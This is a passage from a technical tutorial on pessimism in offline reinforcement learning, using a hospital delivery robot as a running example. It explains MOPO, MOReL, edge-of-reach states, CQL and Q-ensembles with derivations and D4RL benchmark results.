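| Errors compound | Holds, but the test trips include the effect | Holds where mistakes are hard to undo | Holds where mistakes are hard to undo |
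| Optimisation finds the misses | Weak | Moderate, through errors that the model and detector share | Strong |
| Scores depend on each other | Holds, but whole-trip thresholds deal with it | Holds, and old trips give no valid threshold | Holds, and each update can invalidate the threshold |
| The alarm comes too late | Holds for irreversible steps | Holds for irreversible steps | Holds for irreversible steps |

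An offline learner starts in the middle column because its logs come from another policy. Supervised trips can move it to the left column, but they require the contact with the real environment that offline learning was meant to avoid. If the hospital cannot risk those trips, it has to limit how far the policy departs from the logs during training.

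## Pessimism about learned dynamics: MOPO and MOReL

MOPO and MOReL, two offline reinforcement learning algorithms from 2020, train a policy in a learned dynamics model. To keep the policy close to the logged data, they give low rewards in unfamiliar states. MOPO lowers the reward wherever the model may be wrong, and MOReL ends the simulated episode there. Their guarantees hold only with a valid upper bound on the model's error, but in practice both use an estimate instead.

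### Pessimistic value iteration

The general case for pessimism doesn't need a dynamics model. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved it for tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$ and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action at step $h$, it uses the logs to estimate the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Write $(\mathcal{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a)$ for the true quantity and $(\hat{\mathcal{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a)$ for the estimate, where $\hat V_{h+1}$ contains the values already computed for the following step. The algorithm subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$,

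$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = (\hat{\mathcal{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - \Gamma_h(s,a),$$

clips the result to the range of possible values, and picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ in each state.

The penalty must be what Jin and colleagues call an uncertainty quantifier. With probability at least $1-\xi$ over the draw of the dataset, the inequality

$$\left|(\hat{\mathcal{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - (\mathcal{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\right| \le \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

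has to hold for every state, action and step at once. A bound that holds at each place separately 99 percent of the time would not be enough, because the learner would tend to find the places where it fails. The condition is about value only. If the sway of the robot's trolley makes no difference to the delivery, the learner needs no penalty for predicting the sway badly.

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the learned one. If the penalty meets the condition, then

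$$V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

For the proof, let $\iota_h = \mathcal{B}_h \hat V_{h+1} - \hat Q_h$ be the amount by which the estimate falls short of the truth at one step. The loss on the left is at most

$$\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h] \;-\; \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h].$$

Without a penalty, the second sum is the problem, because overestimates make $\iota_h$ negative and the learned policy favors the states and actions that are overestimated. This is the optimizer's curse again, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. A valid penalty keeps $\iota_h$ at or above zero everywhere, so the second sum can only reduce the loss. It also keeps $\iota_h$ to at most $2\Gamma_h$, since the estimation error and the penalty each contribute at most $\Gamma_h$, and this gives the bound.

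The expectation in the bound is over the best policy's route, so the logs need not cover bad options, as in the choice among ten corridors. Suppose the best way to the ward is the east corridor, the trip takes 17 steps, and $\Gamma$ is 0.01 at each step. The robot then loses at most 0.34, however little data the logs contain on the north corridor. If the best route goes north instead, $\Gamma$ there is as large as the whole possible reward and the bound is useless, but the same proof still works for any route the logs cover.

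For problems in which the dynamics and rewards are linear in $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$, Jin and colleagues give a formula for a valid penalty:

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\text{logged } (s',a')} \phi(s',a')\,\phi(s',a')^\top .$$

If each state and action has its own feature, this penalty reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of visits, which is almost the same as the count-based penalty for the ten corridors. With shared features, trips through similar corridors also lower the penalty. If the logs cover the best policy's route, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ logged trips. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the general bound by more than factors of $d$ and $H$ (and logarithms). All of this requires that the logs come from the environment in which the robot will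 run, so it doesn't protect the robot if the floors have been waxed since the logs were recorded.

### From model error to lost reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) derived a similar guarantee in *MOPO* for a policy trained inside a learned dynamics model. Let $T$ be the true dynamics and $\hat T$ the learned ones, and let $\eta_T(\pi)$ and $\eta_{\hat T}(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in each. The goal is to maximise $\eta_T(\pi)$, but the learner can compute only $\eta_{\hat T}(\pi)$.

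Imagine trips that start in the model and switch to the real building after $j$ steps. With $j = 0$ the whole trip is real, and as $j$ grows it becomes wholly simulated. A trip that switches after $j$ steps and one that switches after $j+1$ differ in a single move, and that move matters only through the value of the state it leads to:

$$G^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

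Here $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected discounted reward from $s'$ onwards in the real building. Adding up the differences for all $j$ cancels everything except the two ends, which gives the telescoping lemma:

$$\eta_{\hat T}(\pi) - \eta_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\, G^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The equation is exact. Its states are those the policy visits inside the model, so a model can be accurate on every logged state and still badly overestimate the return of a policy that visits states outside the log.

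The learner can't compute $G^\pi$, which depends on the true values, but it can limit its size. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, every value lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

$$|G^\pi(s,a)| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}\big(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a)\big).$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of next states. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It is harsh on deterministic movement, because a prediction that is one centimetre off has a distance of 1. A bound that is less harsh on small errors multiplies the distance between the predicted and real positions by $L$, the most that the value can change per metre. Yu and colleagues prefer the total variation bound when nothing more is known about the task, because a learner usually can't check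 what $L$ is.

Now suppose the learner has an error estimate $u(s,a)$ that is never smaller than the true distance between $\hat T$ and $T$. Let $c$ be the largest possible value of a state and set $\lambda = \gamma c$. MOPO trains the policy in the learned model with the penalised reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a).$$

By the lemma, the penalised return $\tilde\eta(\pi)$ in the model is never higher than the real return $\eta_T(\pi)$. Write $\varepsilon_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}[\sum_t \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)]$ for the total error estimate that a policy accumulates. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the penalised reward and $\pi$ is any other policy, then

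$$\eta_T(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde\eta(\pi) \;=\; \eta_{\hat T}(\pi) - \lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi) \;\ge\; \eta_T(\pi) - 2\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi).$$

The second inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ is optimal in the penalised model, and the last because the model may underestimate the return of $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)$. The learned policy is therefore at least as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. The behaviour policy is one such policy because its trips supplied the training data, so MOPO should not do much worse than the controller it replaces.

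### The penalty at the pharmacy junction

Suppose the dynamics model predicts that the north corridor is clear. Without a penalty, going north has a value of 0.860 and going east 0.843, so the robot goes north, toward the stairs. A delivery earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, so no state has a value above 1 and $\lambda$ can be 0.99. Let $u$ be 0.001 on every familiar step. On the first step into the north corridor, $u$ has to be 1 because nothing in the logs rules out stairs there.

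The penalties for the 17 familiar steps east total 0.016, which lowers that route's score from 0.843 to 0.827. The first step north alone carries a penalty of 0.99, and the northern route's score drops to about −0.14. The robot therefore goes east, and the theorem guarantees it a real value of at least $0.843 - 0.031 = 0.812$.

The result depends heavily on $u$. If $u$ for the first step north were 0.01 instead of 1, the northern route would score 0.837 and the robot would go down the stairs. Setting $\lambda$ too high also does harm. An engineer who knew only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 would have to use $c = 1/(1-0.99) = 100$ and $\lambda = 99$. The familiar trip east would then score about −0.71, and if $u$ were 0 for standing still, the robot would never leave the pharmacy.

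### What the MOPO code does

MOPO builds on MBPO, an earlier online algorithm. It first trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the logs, and each model also predicts the reward. It then picks states from the logs and runs the current policy in the models for a few steps from each one. It stores these imagined transitions with the penalised reward, and updates the policy and its Q-values on a mixture of imagined and logged transitions. It alternates between generating transitions and making these updates until training ends.

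No one has a $u$ that provably bounds the error of a neural network across a whole building. Yu and colleagues used

$$u(s,a) = \max_{i}\,\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F,$$

the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member has learned to predict. They say plainly that this estimator lacks theoretical guarantees, and they leave $\lambda$ for the user to tune.

This penalty measures predicted noise, not ensemble disagreement. For the three models that predicted the robot's next movement, it would be about 1.0 at the fire door, whose randomness is familiar, and 0.24 in the unknown north corridor. Their disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of their means, is 0.02 at the door and 0.82 in the corridor. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, MOPO's penalty still tracked real errors almost as well as disagreement did, probably because the simulators were deterministic.

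### Results in 2020

Yu and colleagues used two tasks to test how much MOPO could gain from behaviour outside the logged data. In the first, they took logs of HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to favour jumping. The best logged episode scored 1808.6 under the new rewards. MOPO reached 4016.6, while the best of the methods without a dynamics model reached 1069.9. MBPO, which uses a model but no penalty, reached 2971.4, so most of the gain came from the model. In the second task, a simulated four-legged ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, using logs of it running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2530.9 and MBPO only 13.6, so the penalty was essential there, but MOPO's lead over the best logged episode (2311.9) was small.

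The D4RL results were less consistent. D4RL scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. "Mixed" data come from every stage of an agent's training up to a set level, and "medium-expert" data combine data from a fully trained policy and a weaker one. Walker2d is a simulated two-legged walker. BRAC-v learns without a dynamics model and keeps its policy close to the behaviour policy.

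| Dataset (2020 versions) | MOPO | MBPO, no penalty | BRAC-v | Plain imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, mixed | 67.5 | 49.8 | 0.9 | 11.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 63.3 | 9.7 | 45.3 | 35.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 17.8 | 12.7 | 81.3 | 6.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 23.7 | 56.0 | 0.8 | 111.9 |

MOPO did best where the logs contained many different actions. On the last dataset, copying the logged actions gave a near-perfect policy, and MOPO scored less than a quarter as much. It also did worse than the same kind of learner without a penalty, although the scores varied widely between training runs. According to the theorem, MOPO should have done nearly as well as the good policy that produced much of the data, because that policy's accumulated error should have been small. Either the learned variance was a poor substitute for $u$, or training did not find the best policy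 in the penalised model.

These figures belong to their time. On a later version of the datasets, MOPO scores 81.6 on Hopper medium-expert and plain imitation only 53.9.

### MOReL's hard boundary

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair $(s,a)$ is known if the learner can guarantee that $D_{TV}(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a)) \le \alpha$. Otherwise it is unknown, even if the model happens to be right there. In the known region, the simulated agent moves and earns rewards as the model predicts. Any unknown pair sends it to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.

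With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, being stuck in HALT is worth −100. Turning north is therefore worth −99, compared with −0.14 under MOPO's penalty. Both methods keep the robot out of the corridor, but they treat small risks differently. For a step with $u = 0.05$, MOPO reduces the reward by about 0.05. MOReL leaves the reward unchanged if $\alpha$ is at least 0.05 and ends the trip if $\alpha$ is lower. Under MOReL, a one percent chance of entering the unknown region early in a trip reduces a policy's expected return by about 1, which is more than a delivery is worth. Yu and colleagues consider MOPO's softer penalty an advantage because the policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. MOReL's hard boundary also has an advantage, since a high reward beyond it can never outweigh the penalty.

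Suppose that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, that $\kappa = R_{\max}$, that the learner knows where trips start, and that it finds the best policy in this pessimistic model. The bound of Kidambi and colleagues is then

$$\eta_T(\pi^*) - \eta_T(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,\tau}\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. If it never does, the second term is zero. As in pessimistic value iteration, what counts is how well the data cover a good policy. The numbers themselves are of little practical use. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the factor in front of $\alpha$ is 39,600, so $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.0000026 to bring that term down to 0.1.

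In practice, MOReL determines what is known from the largest disagreement between any two ensemble members. At publication, it had the best score on 12 of 20 task-dataset combinations, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm.

### The edge-of-reach problem

If these methods work by guarding against model errors, a better model should help them, and a perfect one should make the penalty unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned dynamics with the true simulator and changing nothing else. With no model uncertainty, every penalty of this kind is zero, so all the methods that share MOPO's training procedure become the same algorithm. The table shows MOBILE, a later method with a more refined penalty, and RAVL, the fix that Sims and colleagues propose.

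| Dataset (later versions) | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

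With perfect dynamics, the penalty-based method collapsed on all three Walker2d datasets and two of the three Hopper datasets. On HalfCheetah, one score fell by 22 percent and the other two hardly changed, so Sims and colleagues' claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong there.

The cause is the short simulated trips. Errors build up over long runs, so implementations start from a logged state and stop after $k$ steps, well before the task ends. Suppose the robot's logs cover the first ten metres of a corridor, the robot moves at most one metre per step, and $k = 5$. The simulated robot can reach the 15-metre mark only on its last step, so no simulated trip continues from there.

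The 15-metre mark appears only as the end point of a step, so bootstrapping uses its value but training never corrects it. If the network happens to start with a value of 3 there, the update for the 14-metre mark is

$$Q(14, \text{forward}) \leftarrow 0 + 0.99 \times 3 = 2.97,$$

and after a few more rounds the 10-metre mark is worth $0.99^5 \times 3 \approx 2.85$. A delivery is worth less than 1, so the robot drives away from the ward towards a place about which it has learned nothing. Every prediction of the dynamics model in this example is correct.

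A state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the final step $k$ of a simulated rollout but no policy can reach it sooner. These states cause the same problem that actions missing from the logged data cause for learners without a dynamics model. Simulated rollouts let the agent try those missing actions, but it still can't try actions from edge-of-reach states because the rollouts end there.

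Two further results support this explanation. In a two-dimensional toy world with perfect dynamics, Sims and colleagues used rollouts of 10 steps for a task that takes 30. The value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy led the agent to an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Training succeeded when they supplied correct values at the edge-of-reach states, a change that affected only 0.4 percent of sampled states. The second result is from Walker2d, with a learned model and no penalty. Model errors could have produced the enormous value estimates only if the model had predicted rewards of around $10^8$, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

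The penalties still helped because dynamics models tend to be more uncertain far from the logged states, which is also where the edge-of-reach states lie. Sims and colleagues found that the usual penalties are positively correlated with the uncertainty of the value estimates. They conclude that these methods had been fixing the edge-of-reach problem by accident.

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) fixes it directly. It trains $N$ Q-functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

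$$Q^{n}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^{i}\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The Q-functions agree at states where training has corrected them and differ at edge-of-reach states, so their minimum is low at the edge. Model-free learners use the same minimum, but in their case it penalises any action that the behaviour policy would not have taken. RAVL's simulated trips already contain the new policy's actions, so the minimum mainly affects states at the edge. RAVL roughly matched the best penalty-based method with learned models and, as the table shows, kept working with perfect models.

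None of this contradicts MOPO's theorem, which is about the best policy over complete trips in the penalised model, whereas MOPO's code cuts trips short and fills in the rest with learned values. The criticism also applies to any version of MOReL that does this, but not to its idealised form, which plans over complete trips. It doesn't show that model errors are harmless in general. Sims and colleagues point out that models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and they recommend combining both kinds of pessimism where models are less accurate.

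### Uncertainty-aware models of real robots

Model errors caused trouble for ANYmal D, a four-legged walking robot. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a network that predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and commands. The network has five output heads on one shared body. Unlike MOPO, the method penalises disagreement, measured as the spread of the five predictions. For each update, the policy practises for 100 simulated steps, or two seconds of walking, in 4,096 imagined copies of the robot.

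The result depended strongly on $\lambda$. At 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the model but collided or failed to walk when Li and colleagues tested them on the true dynamics. At 2 or more, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements. A value of 1 produced a good walking policy. High reward in the model followed by failure on the true dynamics is consistent with a policy exploiting model errors. In the Walker2d case, by contrast, the predicted rewards were realistic. Tuning $\lambda$ offline is awkward because reward in the model is a misleading guide, and the alternative is to test each candidate on the robot.

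Li and colleagues then trained a policy without a physics simulator, using about one hour of data (about 180,000 transitions) from the physical robot. As evidence that it worked on the robot, they provide a video but no count of falls or successes. The data came from a competent controller and contained no falls or collisions, so the model had to be accurate only for ordinary walking. The penalty discouraged the policy from trying anything else.

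Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the released code and model for this system, now called RWM-U. Over 100 simulated steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the prediction error, so it is a good guide to which predictions are worse, but it underestimates the size of the errors. Only 4.6 percent of the true outcomes lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68 percent for a calibrated estimate. One reason is that the code feeds the average of the five predictions back to all the heads after each step, so their differences never accumulate. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33 percent.

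*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), a longer study, reports that the spread would have had to be 6.6 times larger to cover 68 percent of outcomes one step ahead, and 31 times larger over 100 steps. Singh argues that $\lambda$ can make up for a constant factor but not for one that grows during the run. MOPO's derivation weakens this objection because, in the telescoping lemma, the penalty at each step has to cover only the error of that step, starting from the simulated state, and not the error that has built up since the run began. The spread is still too small at one step, and the shortfall may differ between states.

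MOPO's original penalty would have been useless here. The released code trains each head's standard deviation $\sigma$ by drawing a random prediction and squaring its error, which on average gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \sigma\epsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

The loss is smallest at $\sigma = 0$, no matter how noisy the robot is. In the released model, the learned standard deviations were 1,827 times smaller than the actual one-step prediction error.

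Singh also trained policies in 33 versions of the model and tested them in a hand-built physics simulation. In versions whose heads disagreed more than those of the released model, policies trained with the same penalty learned to end their imagined episodes at once, because this avoided further penalties. Better predictions did not reliably give better policies. Singh briefly retrained eighteen copies of the model on data from the test simulation. All eighteen predicted that simulation better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but thirteen produced policies that failed. The tests covered one robot with one gait and did not use hardware.

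### Replacing the fixed penalty

A penalty on disagreement between predicted states applies even when the disagreement doesn't affect the task. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, avoid this by comparing the values of the predicted states. Their method, PhyB, draws ten dynamics models from a larger pool for each round of training. For a given state and action, it computes the expected value $q_i$ of the next state under each model, keeps the five lowest, and averages them with weights proportional to $e^{-q_i/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is now a temperature, set to 0.33.

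Suppose three of the retained models give the next state in the north corridor values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0. Their plain average is 0.5, but with these weights it is about 0.13, because the model that predicts stairs, and so gives the value of 0, gets 83 percent of the weight. If the three models disagreed about the trolley's sway but all gave a value of 0.84, the result would be 0.84, with no penalty. The method can't help when every model makes the same mistake, and its guarantee requires that the true dynamics are very probably among the sampled models.

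PhyB averaged 91.0 over 18 D4RL datasets, using the same settings for all of them. Lin and colleagues list 65.1 for MOReL and 88.2 for PMDB, an earlier method that also maintains a distribution over models. They tested a currency-trading task as well, where the exchange rate moves randomly and learned variance therefore reflects real noise. MOPO scored 64.7 on this task and PhyB scored 101.6, but two other methods came within two points of PhyB. On three medium-expert datasets, the least pessimistic setting they tried, which drew only five models and kept them all, did better than their default. Replacing the penalty removes $\lambda$, but the user still has to choose how pessimistic the agent should be.

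If the agent can keep learning after deployment, it can postpone that choice. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes HiP3, which trains a pool of policies offline, some favouring high predicted reward and others low uncertainty. In its motivating experiments, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic one did best when gravity, friction and rewards had changed. HiP3 therefore keeps several candidates, picks one at each step according to the current state, and improves it with new data. After 100,000 steps on four changed tasks, it averaged 82.1, compared with 62.6 for a version that trained its pool with five fixed weightings of reward and uncertainty. Performance still drops at the start of online learning, so a hospital using this method would have to tolerate some bad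 trips before the robot improved.

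## Pessimism about values: CQL and Q-ensembles

A learner can also train its Q-values directly on the logged transitions, without a dynamics model. It then has no simulated trajectories to penalise, so the pessimism has to go into the Q-values. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that the new policy takes more often than the behaviour policy did. Q-ensembles train many Q-functions and use the lowest value that any of them gives. Of the two methods, only the ensemble is designed to measure epistemic uncertainty.

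### How a missing action inflates the rest

A learner of this kind moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the new policy would take in $s'$. The state $s'$ always comes from the logs, but $a'$ may not. If the network overvalues turning north at the pharmacy junction, the policy learns to turn north, and the error enters the target for every logged step into the junction. As with edge-of-reach states, training never corrects this error.

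In a lookup table the error would stay the same size, because no update would change the entry for north, but a neural network can make it grow. Suppose the logged data includes the robot waiting at the junction, which earns no reward and leaves it there, and the network extrapolates so that the value of north is always 5 percent above the value of waiting. Each round of updates sets the value of waiting to 0.99 times the value of north, which multiplies both by about 1.04. After 100 rounds they are about 48 times as large.

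Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of inflation on Hopper. They tried a standard safeguard from online learning, training several Q-functions and using the lowest estimate. With data from a mediocre policy, two Q-functions overestimated the learned policy's value by about 26 trillion, and 20 still overestimated it by 885,000.

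### The CQL loss

In each round, CQL looks for the Q-function that minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $y$ is the usual target, computed with the Q-function from the round before. Minimising the first expectation lowers the Q-values of the actions that the current policy $\pi$ would take in logged states. The minus sign in front of the next one means that the Q-values of logged actions go up. The squared term fits the Bellman target, as in ordinary Q-learning. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the lowering and raising count against the fit.

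For a lookup table, the effect has an exact formula. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the behaviour policy and $B(s,a)$ the average target for a state and action. The part of the loss that involves $Q(s,a)$ is, for a given state,

$$\alpha\big[\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big]Q(s,a) + \tfrac12\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big[Q(s,a)-B(s,a)\big]^2 .$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = B(s,a) - \alpha\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right].$$

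Suppose the old controller went east with probability 0.9 and south with probability 0.1, the new policy chooses each half the time, and $\alpha = 1$. The value of going east rises by $1 - 0.5/0.9 = 0.44$. The value of going south falls by $0.5/0.1 - 1 = 4$. The new policy's expected value therefore falls by $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 0.44 = 1.78$. For the old controller's own mixture the two changes cancel, since $0.9 \times 0.44 = 0.1 \times 4$. In general the policy's value falls by $\alpha$ times

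$$\sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)},$$

which is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

A weight of 1 would be far too large for a robot whose deliveries are worth at most 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the fall is only 0.018 per step, but if every state were like this junction, the discounted total would be 100 times that, or 1.78, which is still more than a delivery is worth.

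For the north corridor, $\pi_\beta$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. In a lookup table, north has no Bellman target to counter the decrease in its value, so the value would fall without limit as long as the policy gave north any probability. A network restrains the decrease because changing its output for north also changes its output for logged actions.

The most widely used version of CQL weights each action by $e^{Q(s,a)}$ when lowering values, instead of lowering the values of the policy's own actions. This turns the first term into $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. If north has a value of 3 and east and south each have 0.8, north receives 82 percent of the downward pressure. It is sensible to lower the highest values most because they are the most likely to be overestimates. Adding this version of CQL to an existing Q-learning program takes about 20 lines of code.

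### What the theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's estimated value in each logged state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This does not hold for every Q-value, because the raising term increases some of them, such as the value of going east. Without that term, every Q-value would be a lower bound, but a much looser one. On the same Hopper data, the policy's estimated value was then 157 below its real return, compared with 7 for full CQL.

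The guarantee holds only if every action that the policy uses occurs in the data for that state, so it does not cover the north corridor. The weight $\alpha$ must also be large enough to outweigh sampling error. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of visits $n$ to the least visited state, so four times the data allows half the weight. It is also inversely proportional to the sum above, so it grows without limit as the new policy approaches the old one. This is a minor problem because the only unprotected error there is ordinary sampling noise in well-covered actions.

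During training, the policy has to change slowly compared with the Q-function, so Kumar and colleagues gave it a learning rate ten times smaller. Their proofs cover lookup tables, linear functions and some very wide networks, but they left a rigorous analysis of deep networks in general to later work.

CQL's penalty does not depend on epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the logs contain 10 southward trips out of 100, or 10,000 out of 100,000. A count-based penalty $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ would shrink from $0.32\beta$ to $0.01\beta$, because the larger dataset gives a much better estimate of the value of going south. CQL subtracts $4\alpha$ in both cases. The theory permits a smaller $\alpha$ with the larger dataset, but the loss does not adjust $\alpha$. CQL penalises an action when the new policy chooses it with higher probability than it had in the data, which is a good proxy for uncertainty when data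 are scarce but a poor one when they are plentiful.

CQL also doesn't lower Q-values in unfamiliar states. Kumar and colleagues point out that training never uses Q-values from such states, because every $s'$ comes from the logs, but the deployed policy may reach them. If the robot takes the lift to the basement, the network extrapolates its Q-values there, and no part of the loss has pushed them down.

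### CQL's results in 2020

CQL's advantage was largest on data from a mixture of policies. On Hopper data from a random policy and an expert, it scored 110.5 on the D4RL scale, while the best earlier method scored 11.1. On Walker2d, the scores were 91.1 and 2.7. On data from a single policy, CQL scored about the same as the best earlier method.

CQL also made progress on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. The training data contains runs along arbitrary paths, so the learner has to combine parts of different runs. CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7 on the two medium mazes, where no other method exceeded 8, and about 15 on the large ones, where all the others scored zero. When trained on 1 percent of another agent's Atari data, it scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, against 384 for the next best method. With 10 percent of the data, an earlier method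 did better than CQL on two of the five games.

### The lowest of many Q-functions

Twenty Q-functions did not stop the inflation on Hopper, but a larger number does. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) started with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm that trains a policy alongside two Q-functions, and changed only the number of Q-functions. Like RAVL, their method, SAC-N, uses the lowest of $N$ estimates in every target. It also trains the policy to maximise this minimum.

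The minimum acts as a lower confidence bound. If the $N$ estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest averages about $m - 0.56\sigma$ for two Q-functions, $m - 1.54\sigma$ for ten and $m - 3.04\sigma$ for 500. These offsets are the same as in the optimizer's curse, with the sign reversed. Suppose the estimates for going east have mean 0.84 and standard deviation 0.01, and those for going north have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. With two Q-functions, the average minimum is still higher for north (1.22) than for east (0.83), but with ten it drops to 0.73 for north, below the 0.82 for east.

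Unlike CQL, SAC-N lets the policy take an unlogged action if all the Q-functions give it a high value. An and colleagues found that SAC-N's policies chose actions further from the logged ones than CQL's did. SAC-N also scored higher, averaging 84.5 over 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 73.7 for CQL when the same researchers ran it.

SAC-N can need a large ensemble, which Chenreddy and Delage describe as a common drawback of the method. Five Q-functions or fewer were enough for logs that covered an agent's whole training history, which contain many different actions, but several Hopper datasets needed between 200 and 500. Since going from ten Q-functions to 500 only doubles the penalty for a given spread in their estimates, the main problem must have been that the spread was too small.

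An and colleagues traced this to the slopes of the Q-functions. Suppose three of them agree that driving at the logged speed of 1 metre per second is worth 0.8, and their values rise by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for each extra metre per second. At 1.5 metres per second they give 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10. The lowest of these is above 0.8, so the policy speeds up, away from the data. If the slopes were $-0.5$, 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the lowest value at 1.5 would be 0.55 and the policy would stay put. More generally, if all the Q-functions agree at a logged action $a$, then a short step $k$ in direction $w$ gives

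$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^\top\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\, w,$$

which is small whenever the gradients line up along $w$.

Their improved method, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a term to the loss that penalises similar gradients at logged actions. It averaged 85.2 with at most 50 Q-functions. On the hardest Hopper dataset it took 30.8 seconds per 1,000 training steps and 1.8 gigabytes of memory, against 44.1 seconds and 5.1 gigabytes for SAC-N with 500. The scores differed much more on a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen, where EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N 9.5 with only 5,000 logged transitions. However, the added term creates part of the disagreement between Q-functions, so the size of the spread depends on the strength of that term as well as on the amount of data.

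### Why the members need their own targets

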